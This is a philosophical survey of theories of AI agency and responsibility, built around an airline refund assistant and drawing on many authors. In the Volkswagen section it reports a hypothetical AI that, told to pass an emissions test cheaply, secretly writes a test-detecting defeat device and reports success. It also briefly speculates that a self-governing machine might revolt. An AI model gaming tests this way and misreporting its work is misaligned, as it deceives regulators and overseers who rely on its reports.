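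Barandiaran and Almendros think that users have a genuine experience of conversation with a chatbot, even though nobody is on the other side. They rely on a theory that compares social interaction to dancing with someone rather than playing chess by mail. Each turn in a conversation is incomplete, and the speaker anticipates a response, as when asking a question. People can also supply the response themselves, for instance when they imagine talking to an absent friend. A chatbot's replies come from outside, but the user still has to imagine somebody who means them, whom Barandiaran and Almendros call a ghost or phantom.

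Suppose the assistant in C tells the customer, "I've cancelled your booking." She may well be furious with the assistant. If Barandiaran and Almendros are right, "I" doesn't refer to anyone, and she should complain to the airline instead.

### Looking for the people responsible

If the assistant only performs operations, any responsibility for the refund lies with people. This is one reason Barandiaran and Almendros object to Floridi's phrase "agency without intelligence", which they think misplaces human agency and responsibility. They prefer to describe language models as collective intelligence without agency, because the models' abilities come from a vast amount of human writing.

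The developers who trained the model are one candidate for responsibility. They choose the text it learns from, the criteria for rewarding its answers and any written principles it has to follow. Barandiaran and Almendros stress how few people and organisations have the resources to train a leading language model, whereas for about forty years, they say, a fourteen-year-old hacker had roughly the same computing power as a big corporation.

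The airline manager who connected the model to the payment system may also be responsible. It would be strange to blame the customer, who only asked the assistant a question. Calling the refund an operation does not settle how to divide responsibility between the developers and the manager, or whether either did anything wrong.

In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), van Lier argues that a language model and its user write a text together as a single "collaborative agent", in which the user supervises by choosing prompts and judging the results. This describes someone drafting a letter with ChatGPT well, but it fits deployment C poorly, because the customer did not know there was anything to supervise and the airline had removed the clerk who could have done it.

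Removing the clerk has another drawback. Barandiaran and Almendros warn that language automata take people, who can disobey, out of the exercise of power. A clerk whose manager told her to reject valid claims could refuse or tell a journalist. A language model might refuse too, but its developers would have had a large influence on when it did.

### Midtended agency

So far, people have formed the intentions and the machine has carried out operations. Barandiaran and Almendros think these roles are no longer separate when a model contributes to an intention that a person is still forming. They call the result "midtended" agency because it falls between what a person intends internally and what a person does with an external aid such as a notebook.

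Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, give an example from human conversation. At a conference, you are explaining that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but that his writing is too… and you cannot find the word. A colleague suggests "abstruse", which is the word you needed, so you use it and carry on. The opinion is still yours, although your colleague supplied part of it.

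Writing normally involves two processes, producing words and judging whether they are right. With pen and paper, both depend on the writer. Software that completes sentences takes part in the first, using what the writer has just typed and perhaps her earlier documents. She may then recognise a sentence as her own even though she did not write it. A notebook can't cause this, because it only gives back what its owner put in.

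Suppose a clerk at the airline is replying to a passenger who missed a flight because of a funeral. She types "Unfortunately, your" and the software suggests "fare does not qualify for a refund". She has not decided whether to give a refund, but the sentence sounds right, so she accepts it and sends the email. The refusal is a mediated effect because she made a decision after the software produced its output, but the output also helped produce that decision.

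This makes it harder to blame the clerk alone. She is answerable for the email, but if the model tends to complete such sentences with refusals, its developers and the manager who installed it helped form her intention. Requiring her to review every finished email might not help much, because by then she would be checking a view she already took to be her own. Deployment B is safer in this respect, since the clerk there receives a complete draft and can compare it with what she independently thinks.

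None of this excuses the clerk. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) argues that researchers who delegate intellectual work to AI are no less responsible for mistakes in the final product, though they may sometimes share that responsibility with the people who designed the technology. The clerk, too, could be fully responsible without being the only one responsible. Noller (2025), who also draws on embodied theories of mind, concludes that language models should be governed as parts of extended human agency rather than as autonomous moral subjects.

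Barandiaran and Almendros base the idea of midtention on what it is like to write with such software, not on experiments. They make a good case that it can happen, but it is unclear how often people form intentions they would not have formed without the software.

### Tool-using agents

Much of the argument about asymmetry concerns a chatbot that waits for a prompt, and a tool-using agent waits much less. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that additions such as memory, planning and tools make a difference. With them, a model can give commands to itself. If it writes a plan, stores it and reads it back later, its own output partly replaces the user's prompts. Barandiaran and Almendros say that this shifts some of the asymmetry towards the model, but deny that it produces a genuine agent, because the system still has neither individuality nor norms of its own.

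They also doubted that such systems worked very well, observing that agents built on language models scored far below people in tests and that mistakes build up when nobody is there to catch them. In their example, a system that is 98% accurate at baking a cake could still end up with eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each step independently has a 98% chance of success, a fifty-step task succeeds only about 36% of the time.

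Those doubts are now out of date. A report from the evaluation organisation METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that public models are rapidly getting better at work that matters for AI research and development, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

How much this matters depends on the condition. Better performance does not bring a model closer to individuality, because a model that can finish a long project is no better at maintaining itself than one that can only answer a question. Nor does it bring a model closer to normativity, because getting better at meeting a standard does not make the standard the model's own. It does matter for asymmetry. When a single request leads to thousands of steps, most of what the system does next depends on what it has just done, and the user's prompt explains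 less of the detail. Today's agents therefore come much closer to meeting this condition than the ChatGPT of 2024 did.

Barandiaran and Almendros left open whether a machine could complete long tasks efficiently without genuine agency. If their conditions for agency are right, machines now seem able to do so. Another impressive AI system would therefore not refute their theory, but we also learn very little about what a system can do from knowing that it is not an agent in their sense.

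### Does an agent have to be alive?

The main objection is that these conditions exclude every non-living thing, whatever it does to the world. Under them, a bacterium can act, but the airline's assistant could not, even if it ran the whole company for ten years, setting fares, buying aircraft and dismissing staff. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, objects more generally that theories that look for agency in a system's internal organisation are usually based on what familiar agents have inside them. Wong includes the 2009 conditions among these theories, and thinks that such theories risk chauvinism unless there is some reason why a different organisation could not support agency.

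Barandiaran and Almendros do give a reason for their view. An observer could say that the assistant in C was trying to cancel a ticket, satisfy a customer, or produce a valid line of text. If nothing is at stake for the assistant, it is hard to see what would make one of these its real purpose. The bacterium needs the sugar to survive, so the purpose of its swimming does not depend on the observer.

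Barandiaran and Almendros can also deny that the conditions exclude machines by definition. Their concern is how a system's processes are organised, and they say that genuine digital agency may still be possible, although systems like today's language models might never meet the stronger requirements. If the airline made its assistant pay for its own computing time out of the money it saved, and shut it down when the money ran out, the assistant's survival would depend on its behaviour. Barandiaran and Almendros would presumably reply that the airline had imposed this rule, whereas a bacterium's needs arise from its own metabolism. But a bacterium did not choose its chemistry either, and it isn't obvious how much of its own organisation a system has to produce before its needs count as its own.

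Finally, they never suggest that a system is safe because it is not an agent, though they speculate that a lack of agency could be a safety feature, since a machine that set its own norms might accept commands but might also revolt. Their position is a fair answer to anyone who takes "it does not act" as reassurance. It also means that a regulator who wants to prevent unwanted refunds will need another concept, such as direct effects.

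The three conditions are of limited use for assigning responsibility. A bacterium meets all three, yet nobody holds it responsible for an infection, so the clerk's responsibility must depend on something more, such as her ability to understand reasons. A critic could ask whether a machine might have that ability without having to keep itself alive. To conclude that only people can be answerable for the refund, Barandiaran and Almendros would need to show that nothing can understand reasons unless something is at stake for it. Many people find that plausible, but the three conditions don't establish it.

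### Tests that do not require life

Other philosophers want a stricter test than Floridi's without requiring agents to be alive. Van Lier, drawing on Helen Steward, proposes that agents are entities that things can be "up to". *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), which van Lier wrote with Muñoz-Gil, gives the example of a cat. It can be up to the cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. Someone who knows the cat can guess roughly what it will do, but not exactly, because its behaviour also depends on its individual history.

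Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil turn this into a threshold for agency. An agent's actions must depend on its accessible history, a repertoire it can adapt, and its environment, and must change these in turn. The agent must also be able to form goals beyond the ones it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack open food with a stone may start trying to crack open other things.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil applied the test to two systems built on language models. Coscientist could search the web, write code and run chemistry experiments in a real laboratory. It failed the test because it had a fixed set of four modules and its memory reset after each experiment. The other system was a simulated town whose characters remembered what happened to them. When one character organised a Valentine's party, others heard about it and changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought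 these characters were arguably agents, but only inside the simulation. They concluded that the systems of 2024 were not yet agents in the real world, but that a system combining the two designs might soon be one.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's test and the three conditions can give opposite answers. The bacterium fails their test because they exclude single-celled organisms, whose reactions seem to depend on their species and not on what each one has learned. A refund assistant that remembered its past cases, wrote itself new tools and developed new aims might pass, although it would still not be alive. The assistant in C, which starts afresh with every customer, would fail both tests.

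Wong recommends a way of looking for a definition rather than offering one. Philosophers usually ask whether a movement was an action or just happened, and they assume that the person who moved is an agent. With a machine, we first have to ask whether it can act at all. We can study its internal organisation, as a physiologist would, or watch what it does, as a field biologist would. Behaviour alone is a poor guide, because people readily see agency even in geometric shapes moving around a screen, but looking only at internal organisation could lead us to overlook an unfamiliar kind of agent.

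Wong therefore asks for both. Reinforcement learning might give ChatGPT goals of a kind, but Wong remained cautious, partly because ChatGPT did badly on tests of abstract reasoning at the time. Better scores would not settle the matter. Wong doubts that benchmarks for AI agents measure agency at all, since they mostly consist of tasks that would require agency if a person did them. To count the assistant in C as an agent, Wong would also want to know which more specific abilities let it issue refunds, and what in the model produces them.

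## The view that conversation makes a machine a social partner

Barandiaran and Almendros hold that people really experience a conversation with a chatbot, although nobody is on the other side. Other philosophers suspect that the chatbot has some agency, less than a person but more than a hammer. In *Quasi-Sociality*, Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023) consider calling this agency "quasi-social" and suggest that future language models might be junior participants in people's joint activities.

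If the airline's assistant is only a tool, the customer used it much as she would use a ticket machine. If it is some kind of partner, she and the assistant produced the result together, and we can ask how much of it each is responsible for.

### Minimal joint action

Philosophers often study social interaction through joint action, such as two people making a sauce together. On Michael Bratman's influential account, both cooks intend to make the sauce together, each adjusts to what the other is doing, and both know this about each other. So they need to understand well what other people believe and intend.

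Toddlers don't meet all the usual requirements for acting together, yet they seem to do things with their parents. Strasser and Wilby conclude in *The AI-Stance* that these requirements are too strict, and they drop two of them.

Davidson requires an agent to have a whole system of beliefs. Someone who intends to pour a cup of coffee must believe that coffee is a liquid, that liquids pour, and so on. Without these beliefs the intention has no clear content, so Davidson thinks that a creature has either a large network of beliefs or none. Strasser and Wilby reply that infants and animals appear to cooperate without such a network. Davidson's view would also mean that each child jumps from having no intentions to having a complete system of them, whereas children seem to develop gradually.

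The other is John Searle's requirement that an agent be biological. Searle regards mental states as products of living bodies, as digestion is. Strasser and Wilby answer that the way living things are agents may be only one of several.

They then assume by default that some machines can take part in joint action. But refuting two arguments against machine agency does not show that any machine has it. The evidence about infants doesn't easily carry over to machines either, since infants, unlike a refund assistant, grow into full participants.

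The requirements that remain are modest. Strasser (2024), in *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?*, lists them:

- Minimal agency, which does not require consciousness or life.
- Minimal mindreading, the ability to anticipate what the partner will do next, possibly through automatic processes.
- A minimal sense of commitment, such as an expectation that the partner will do their part. Only one partner needs to have it, and in the most minimal case that is the human.
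- An exchange of social information, or a shared model of the situation.

Suppose a storm cancels the customer's flight and the assistant helps her find another. It anticipates that she will want to arrive the same day, and she counts on it to hold a seat while she looks for her passport. This could be a minimal joint action even if the assistant doesn't count on her for anything.

Goals remain a difficulty. Bratman requires each participant to intend the end, so a cook who helps make a hollandaise at gunpoint is not really collaborating. Strasser and Wilby accept that machines do not choose or reconsider their ends, which come from designers and users. They therefore recommend an "AI-stance", in which people treat a machine as fully rational about means but not at all rational about ends, and only within the area it was built for.

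The unwanted refund fits this description rather well, since the assistant handled the payment competently but did not consider whether cancelling made sense for the customer. But the limit looks less firm today than in 2023, because a current language model may well warn a customer that cancelling is a bad idea. It is debatable whether the model is then weighing her ends or just serving one the airline gave it, such as keeping customers happy.

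### Sharing responsibility

Being a social partner would not make the assistant responsible for anything. Strasser (2021), in *Distributed responsibility in human–machine interactions*, holds that a moral agent must be a social agent, but that many social agents, such as animals, are not moral agents. Even a moral agent may have an excuse that relieves it of responsibility. Strasser assumes for the sake of argument that moral agency comes in degrees and that some machines have a little of it, and asks how large their share of responsibility could be.

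She compares two ways of dividing responsibility between partners. We can consider what each partner could foresee and control, or their established roles, such as parent and child. When an adult and a child do something together, both methods usually give the adult the larger share. The methods can conflict when one partner is a machine. If we go by established roles, every machine is a tool, and people bear all the responsibility. But a machine may resemble the adult in that it can process more information than its human partner, react before the person can intervene, and act in ways the person cannot predict.

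Strasser illustrates this with a driving lesson. The instructor bears more responsibility than the learner because she can handle situations that the learner can't. If a driving assistance system with the same abilities took her place, a comparison of abilities would still favour giving the larger share of responsibility to the system. Under our established roles, we would either blame only people or be left with a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems to meet the conditions for responsibility.

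The makers' share of responsibility could shrink too. When an ordinary device fails despite proper handling, we can hold the producer responsible, but the producer of a learning system may be no better than its users at predicting what it will do. In Strasser's view, people still bear some responsibility. They may have a duty to learn about a machine before relying on it, and society may have reason to restrict the production of some machines, such as killer drones.

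This view is hard to apply to the airline. Strasser counts an exchange as social only if both sides can influence the outcome. She classes following a navigation app as tool use, because the driver decides whether to take the advice. Deployment A, where the assistant only answers questions, would be tool use for the same reason, and so would B if the clerk really decides. In C, the customer cannot stop the refund once she has sent her message. Strasser also excludes such cases, because the person contributes too little.

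If the airline changed C so that the customer had ten minutes to reverse any refund, both sides would have some control, and the assistant could qualify for a share of the responsibility. It seems odd that giving the customer more power would make the assistant partly to blame.

The comparison with adults is also doubtful. Adults bear more responsibility than children partly because they understand what is at stake. The assistant calculated a refund faster than any clerk could, but it did not account for what the customer would lose by accepting it. Strasser leaves open whether a lack of full moral agency should outweigh a machine's superior abilities.

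She also acknowledges that nobody knows how to punish a machine, and suggests that it might carry liability insurance. The airline would presumably pay the premiums, so the customer would get the money but the airline would still bear the cost. Another problem is that the assistant seems to be a partner only during the exchange and to become a tool again when someone switches it off. People remain responsible after a conversation ends, and customers usually complain after that point.

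### Kinds and degrees of agency

In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) want philosophers to stop asking whether a system passes a single threshold for agency, such as having intentions or being conscious. They argue that such thresholds work poorly for infants and animals and get in the way of practical questions. They do not try to give chatbots a share of the blame.

Anti-lock brakes release and reapply pressure faster than a driver can notice. Blaming the driver for one of these adjustments would be unfair, so an investigator has to separate what the car did from what the driver did. A threshold for agency that only the driver meets does not help with this.

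There are also different kinds of agency. Symons and Abumusab understand social agency as the ability to respond to social norms and institutions and to intervene in people's dealings with one another. For example, when an ambulance needs to get through a narrow street, pedestrians in Lisbon may expect a car to pull partly onto the pavement, while pedestrians in San Francisco might find this alarming. A self-driving car that drove superbly on a motorway but could not respond to such customs would have a great deal of one kind of agency and very little social agency. A chatbot might have a great deal of social agency and very little of the kind that driving requires.

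Symons and Abumusab support this view with the same three conditions that Barandiaran and Almendros use to deny that chatbots are agents. They find individuality in a conversation because it has distinguishable participants. They find asymmetry and normativity in how a chatbot shapes its replies to fit built-in rules, such as the 23 given to DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. Barandiaran and Almendros would not count rules that engineers chose, whereas Symons and Abumusab accept any norms that the system follows. Since a spam filter follows rules too, their argument depends mostly on the fact that a chatbot converses.

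AbuMusab argues in *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents* that the capacity to converse is enough for social agency. A system has this capacity if it gives coherent and relevant replies, keeps doing so for a reasonable time even when the conversation takes an unforeseen turn, and succeeds often enough, perhaps 70% of the time. On this account, it does not need beliefs or intentions. People often reply indirectly in conversation. For example, if John asks Jane whether she is coming to a party and she says that she has to babysit, she means no. In tests that AbuMusab cites, GPT-4 interpreted such replies correctly 84% of the time, close to the human range of about 86% to 92%.

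Many older customer-service bots fail this test because they only present a menu as a chat. On this view, an airline that replaced its menu with a language model would acquire a social agent in deployment A, and connecting the model to the payment system would not make it more social. In 2021, Strasser would have called deployment A tool use, but by 2024 Strasser was describing exchanges with language models as at least potentially quasi-social. Supporters of the view have not settled whether a partner must share control of an outcome or only keep up its side of a conversation.

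### Harms to relationships and institutions

Symons and Abumusab care about social agency mainly because of harms they think ethicists overlook. Caryn Marjorie, an influencer, charged customers a dollar a minute to talk to CarynAI, a chatbot version of herself sold as a "virtual girlfriend". In May 2023 it had about 1,000 customers, and Marjorie expected it to have 20,000 eventually. An ethicist concerned with individuals would ask whether the customers understood and consented to the service, whether their data was safe, and who owned Marjorie's likeness.

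Symons and Abumusab argue that the service could do damage even if all the answers were satisfactory. People who get used to a partner with no needs of its own may put less effort into human relationships, or expect more convenience from them. This could make dating harder even for people who never use such a service. Symons and Abumusab have the same concern about sex robots, whose users never have to adapt their desires to anyone else's.

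Their other example is Duet, an assistant that Google planned to send to video meetings in a user's place. Each absent user saves time, but if everyone sends an assistant, there is no longer a meeting. Symons and Abumusab admit that few people would miss it, but colleagues may lose something they did not know the meeting provided.

These are mediated effects, and they may appear only when many people change their behaviour, so a review of individual conversations could easily miss them. However, the examples are mostly predictions, and the harms do not clearly depend on chatbots being agents. Symons and Abumusab themselves note that many people suspect social media of weakening trust and close relationships, and a news feed need not be a social agent to do that. Perhaps chatbots differ because they can take a friend's place, but people could study that too without first agreeing on what agency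 is.

### Four grades of partnership

The word "partner" covers relationships from colleague to spouse. In *Interacting with Machines*, Schmidt and Loidolt (2023) sort interactions by whether the human and the machine share a goal and whether people have fully anticipated what the machine may do.

| Grade | Shared goal? | Machine's behaviour fully anticipated? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coordination** | No | Sometimes | A virus scanner that pauses when the user needs the memory |
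| **Collaboration** | Yes | Yes | A care robot with a fully programmed range of behaviour |
| **Cooperation** | Yes | No | A rover that learns its own way around an unknown planet |
| **Social partnership** | Not decisive | Not decisive | Two people working together |

The imaginary rover runs on solar power but keeps taking winding routes through the shade, which its operators think is a mistake. Months later they discover that unknown energy fields would have drained it in the sun. Schmidt and Loidolt say the rover helped create new knowledge, although only the scientists could understand it.

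On one account, collaboration and cooperation are weak forms of partnership, and social partnership is the strong form. Social partners must both be conscious, meaning there is something it is like to be them, and capable of empathy. A robot that works out from the air temperature and someone's face that the person is thirsty does not empathise, because it does not know how thirst feels. Others must also be able to treat each partner as an end in itself, not only as a means.

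The refund assistant's grade depends on whose partner it is supposed to be. It cooperates with the airline, because it shares the airline's goal of serving customers and nobody has anticipated everything that a language model might write. It would also have cooperated with the customer if it had understood her. Because it misread her, they had no common goal and at best they coordinated. Access to the payment system does not affect the grade, and a helpful answer in A is also cooperation.

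A companion chatbot probably cooperates with its user, since both aim at an enjoyable, unscripted conversation. Many users feel that the relationship goes much further. Strasser mentions users of the companion app Replika who felt they had lost their best friend after an update in 2023. Schmidt and Loidolt argue that this feeling does not make the relationship social, because "sociality needs two". They would rather ask whether a machine is reliable than whether we can trust it, since trust involves believing in the other's good will. If so, Replika could not betray its users, though the company behind it could let them down, and this difference matters for any rules on companion chatbots.

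### Agents that cannot be social

In *Artificial interactive systems as non-social agents*, presented at the 2025 congress of the Société de philosophie analytique in Nantes, Franda and Sansò reversed Barandiaran and Almendros's classification, arguing that chatbots and trading programs can act with purpose but cannot enter genuine social relations. They accepted that young children and animals are quasi-social despite lacking adult cognitive abilities, because they have emotions that help them connect with others. Machines, they argued, lack both the abilities and the emotions.

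On this view, the assistant is a subject of action but not of interaction. "Interaction" here must mean more than conversation, since a chatbot can converse. Franda and Sansò can accept that the customer and the assistant exchanged messages and still deny that they had a social relationship.

Strasser agrees with Franda and Sansò that today's machines have no emotions and are unlikely to get them, that some machines act in a minimal sense, and that small children can take part in social life without meeting Bratman's conditions. But she rejects their premise that a participant without adult cognitive abilities must have emotions to be social at all. Franda and Sansò need this premise to exclude machines while including children. Strasser thinks that machines might realise social abilities without emotions.

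Schmidt and Loidolt borrow an example in which a child offers her father an object, sees him hesitate and quickly takes it back, and the two begin a teasing game. A robot could learn to do the same with good timing. Strasser might count this as a minimal joint action, especially since the father can supply the commitment. Franda and Sansò would presumably say that the child teases her father because she enjoys his reaction, and that the robot is not really playing with anyone.

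Neither side has proved its case. Even if children connect with people through emotions, other ways of connecting may be possible. But Strasser still needs to explain what in a machine could play the role that enjoyment plays in a child, and if the human can supply all the commitment, the relationship looks one-sided.

In her proposal about responsibility, Strasser holds that only social agents can be moral agents. On her view, if Franda and Sansò are right, the assistant cannot bear any moral responsibility for the customer's $250 loss, even though it acted when it issued the refund.

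## The view that only people act, with machines as part of what they do

Some philosophers and sociologists refuse to classify the machine by itself. One group holds that only people act, so in deployment C the airline refunded the ticket and the assistant was part of how it did so. Another group attributes the action to an arrangement of people and machines, which in C includes the manager, the engineers, the model and the payment system. The second group is often willing to credit machines with some kind of agency, but doesn't think anyone can understand that agency by examining the machine alone.

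### Keeping the word "agent" for people

Fritz and colleagues begin with how people explain events. When a woman opens a window to air the room, her purpose explains what happened, but when the wind blows it open, the gust is enough to explain it. Naturalists think that people could in principle translate any explanation by purposes into one by physical causes. Their opponents reply that the translation loses what matters most. A man who shoots someone bends his finger, pulls a trigger, fires a bullet and kills a person. "He bent his finger" is true, but it leaves out his intention and his victim, and people sometimes describe their actions this way to hide what they did. An airline manager who says "I only connected two programs" may be doing the same.

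Fritz and colleagues want to keep "agent" for human beings and call the machine a "factor", a "cause" or an "actor". "Actor" is an odd choice, since it sounds at least as human as "agent", but the proposal needs only a word for the machine's contribution that does not also suggest responsibility.

Proponents of this view argue that calling a machine a moral agent adds nothing. Avalanches, chainsaws and rabid dogs cause suffering, and people can study and prevent that suffering without calling any of them moral agents. The label can also do harm, because it may make people too quick to excuse whoever is really responsible.

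One of their examples is a program that Amazon developed to rate job applicants. It gave lower ratings to résumés that mentioned "women's" clubs or teams, and to people who had studied at either of two women-only colleges. Amazon shut the program down after failing to remove the discrimination completely. Fritz and colleagues do not suggest that anyone at Amazon meant to discriminate. But calling the program a sexist agent would not help identify who chose the training data or who decided to rely on the ratings.

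They make a related complaint about Peter-Paul Verbeek, a philosopher of technology who thinks that moral agency emerges from people and technology together. They accept that a recruiter who sees applicants through a program's ratings perceives them differently. But they argue that if agency belongs only to the recruiter and the program together, it becomes hard to say what the recruiter did.

Schreiber (2024), in *Reconsidering Agency in the Age of AI*, takes the opposite position. Schreiber thinks people fear machine agency because they imagine humans and machines competing for it. If agency is the ability to bring about effects, a system can have it without leaving people with any less. For Schreiber, an agent must be the author of its effects, which takes more than ordinary causation but doesn't require intentions. The assistant in C could then have agency while the manager kept all of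 hers. The logic seems right, just as two people who steal something together are both thieves. In practice, though, a company under pressure has an obvious incentive to shift blame onto the assistant.

### What current systems lack

Fritz and colleagues mainly recommend a way of using words. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, instead make a claim about the systems themselves that could be false of future ones. They do not strictly hold the human-only view, because they count bacteria as basic agents.

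They borrow interactivity, autonomy and adaptability from Floridi and Sanders but interpret them more strictly. Like Barandiaran and Almendros, they contrast a bacterium with a language model, whose objectives come from people. They add that the model does not learn from experience as it operates, and conclude that it only looks like an agent. Some of this is out of date. They describe AI as impressive in narrow domains, but current models can do many kinds of work and often change their approach partway through a task when something fails. People still set the objectives, however.

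Their case is stronger if autonomy is meant in the sense philosophers apply to people. An autonomous person acts on values that are her own rather than the product of manipulation or oppression, and she can examine and revise them. She also needs a decent range of options. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a man stuck in a pit who can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. He has a choice, but he is hardly directing his own life. The refund assistant chooses among a few replies and payments, using criteria that came from the airline and the model's developers.

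Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, with values that others imposed on them. Someone with that upbringing may lack full autonomy, but she still acts when she cooks dinner. If the parallel holds, it shows that these systems are not autonomous, but Formosa and colleagues still need to show that they do not act.

Formosa and colleagues also allow that machines could have limited moral agency. A toaster that burns your hand has a morally significant effect, and a toaster with a warning light reflects its designer's concern for safety, but neither toaster deliberates. A machine that weighed competing moral principles across many unfamiliar situations might count as a limited moral agent even if it were not conscious. They admit that its apparent deliberation might be only sophisticated pattern matching. If the deliberation were genuine,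 anyone who still said that only people act would need a reason that didn't depend on what machines lack.

### The Volkswagen emissions fraud

Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, examine a case in which people used software to do something plainly wrong. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that Volkswagen diesel cars contained a "defeat device", software that used sensors to detect when the car was undergoing an emissions test. During a test, the software switched on equipment that reduced emissions by adjusting valves and catalytic converters. In ordinary driving it switched the equipment off, possibly to save fuel or improve performance, and emissions rose to as much as forty times the legal limit.

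Johnson and Verdicchio say that the software had causal agency, meaning that it produced effects, but no intentions. The engineers had intentional agency. According to top management, the engineers realised that the engines could not meet the standard without significant investment, did not want to bring their superiors bad news, and added the device on their own. But management had set the engineers' two goals, a level of performance and a pass in the EPA's test, and had created a culture in which engineers feared failure. Management's intentions are therefore part of the explanation even if nobody at the top meant to break the law.

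Explaining the fraud requires both the software and the engineers' intentions. Studying the software would reveal when the valves moved, but not why moving them was cheating, which depends on the EPA's rules and on what the engineers were trying to do about them. The engineers needed the software to carry out their intentions, because nobody could have adjusted every car by hand whenever a tester arrived. The software also shaped those intentions, since engineers with no way of telling a test from a normal drive would probably not have planned to cheat like this.

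Johnson and Verdicchio therefore attribute the fraud to "triadic agency", which combines a user who wants to achieve something, a designer who makes an artefact to achieve it, and the artefact. By "user" they mean whoever commissions the artefact, so the users were Volkswagen's top managers, not the people who drove the cars. All three contributed to the fraud, but only the people could be responsible for it. In the airline's case, the manager is the user, the engineers are the designers and the assistant is the artefact. The customer is not part of the triad, even though her message set off the refund.

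Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an advanced AI. Management tells the AI to get the car through the test without making it more expensive, and the AI reports success. Later the EPA finds that the AI has written essentially the same defeat device. The scenario was futuristic in 2018, but companies now routinely give a model a goal and let it write the software.

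In Johnson and Verdicchio's view, the AI would still have only causal agency, so it could be neither malicious nor negligent. An investigator should examine management and the people who built the AI. Management may have asked for a system that would solve problems whether or not the solutions were legal. The designers may have ignored an instruction to keep it within the law, or never asked where management would use it. Even if machines one day took over the roles of user and designer, an investigator could trace responsibility back to people who had given a machine a goal without setting adequate limits.

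Their argument that software cannot have intentions is not very strong. They say that computation and intention are different kinds of thing, but admit they have no decisive evidence against the theory that mental states could be computational. Their argument for holding only people responsible is better. They see responsibility as a way to motivate people to behave well, so it belongs with whoever can make harm less likely. An executive who expects to answer for an AI's designs has a reason to check them.

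Developers also change a model's behaviour by rewarding and penalising its outputs in training, so anyone who justifies holding people responsible entirely by the results has to explain how training a model is different. Johnson and Verdicchio could reply that people behave better partly because they believe they are responsible, whereas training works whether or not the model regards itself as responsible.

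### Three grades of action

The contrast between causing and intending leaves no room for the difference between a hammer and a chess program. The sociologists Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer, in *Technik und Handeln* ("technology and action"), propose three grades of action, which they apply to people and machines alike:

- Making a difference: the person or machine changes what would otherwise have happened. A bank clerk and a cash machine both do this when they hand over money.
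- Being able to do otherwise: the person or machine can respond to a new situation. If a customer suddenly wants less money and only small notes, the clerk can oblige, but a simple cash machine carries on with its program.
- Intending: people or machines use words such as "believe" and "want" to interpret or control the behaviour.

The highest grade does not require a mental state. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer point out that we cannot see into other people's minds either, and that we infer their intentions from what they do. They also describe programs whose algorithms use beliefs, desires and intentions as working concepts. These concepts help determine what the program does next, so they are more than a description added afterwards.

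The assistant in C makes a difference, and one that is hard to undo now that the seat costs $650. It could have done otherwise by asking the customer whether she wanted to cancel. If it also writes "the customer wants to cancel, so I should issue a refund" before it acts, and this text influences its next step, then intentional vocabulary helps to control it. The assistant could therefore reach the highest grade even if no one has settled whether it has intentions in Davidson's sense.

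People do not always act at the highest grade. Rammert (2008) suggests in *Where the action is* that only five per cent of what people do would count as actions with reflected intentions. That figure is hard to take literally, but a clerk in B who approves four hundred drafts without opening them may well be acting at a lower grade than the assistant that wrote them.

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer use a separate word, *Interaktivität* or "interactivity", for exchanges between people and technical objects. They want one for cases like an intelligent brake, where the driver presses the pedal but a computer compares the car's speed and weight with the grip of each wheel and issues a different command to prevent a skid. The driver is doing more than using a tool, but she is not dealing with another person. In his later paper, Rammert keeps "interaction" for exchanges between people and adds "intra-activity"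 for exchanges between technical objects, such as the model and the payment program in C. In this vocabulary, even a chatbot that talks fluently takes part in interactivity, not interaction.

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer also ask who flies the tourists to Tenerife. The pilot does, but so does the airline, and the autopilot flies the plane for much of the way. They treat these as partial descriptions of one action spread across many people and machines. An autopilot would never make the trip by itself. After an accident, investigators still need to know whether the pilot could have overridden the software, or whether the software could have corrected the pilot. An airline investigating the refund could similarly ask who, if anyone, could have stopped the payment once the assistant had submitted it.

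This describes what happened well, but how much something acts does not determine how much of the blame it bears. An autopilot, for example, can do most of the flying without being something that can be blamed when things go wrong.

### Agency as something people assign

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, argue that people assign agency to one another, and sometimes to machines, by holding them to account, and that agency is not a property of an individual system. Some of their evidence comes from linguistic anthropology. Speakers of certain languages mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell". In some of these languages, such as Samoan, researchers can find clues in the grammar about whom speakers regard as an agent.

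Their account has two parts, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the capacity to control behaviour, design it for a purpose and anticipate how others will react. Accountability concerns how others treat the behaviour, for example by praising or blaming it, recognising a right to it or imposing a duty. Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of agents from AI research in the 1990s. All six involved controlling behaviour and designing it for a purpose, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's involved any kind of accountability, in that others may expect an agent to return a favour. Timaite and Castelle also criticise Chan and colleagues for describing agency as a matter of degree.

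They suggest asking people who use AI agents whether they would blame an agent for a failure, treat it as truly answerable, or give it a gift and expect one back. The customer might well shout at the refund assistant, but her anger would change nothing because the assistant starts afresh with the next customer. Its explanation may also have little to do with what produced the refund. A more capable assistant would not necessarily do better on these questions, since a system can do months of work without anyone holding it to account.

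Timaite and Castelle worry that calling models "agentic" benefits companies, which can shift blame to an opaque neural network if the public believes that a model is an agent. An airline might say "our assistant made a mistake" when it should say "we made a mistake". They warn that legal personhood for AI agents would allow "agency washing", in which companies escape liability for what their products do. They favour a licensing system in which public institutions decide what a system may do and who answers for it. California has granted and revoked such permission for autonomous vehicles.

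The warning is plausible, but they offer little evidence that the public is already shifting blame in this way. Some research they cite suggests the opposite, since people considering harm caused by a robot tend to look for a human to hold accountable.

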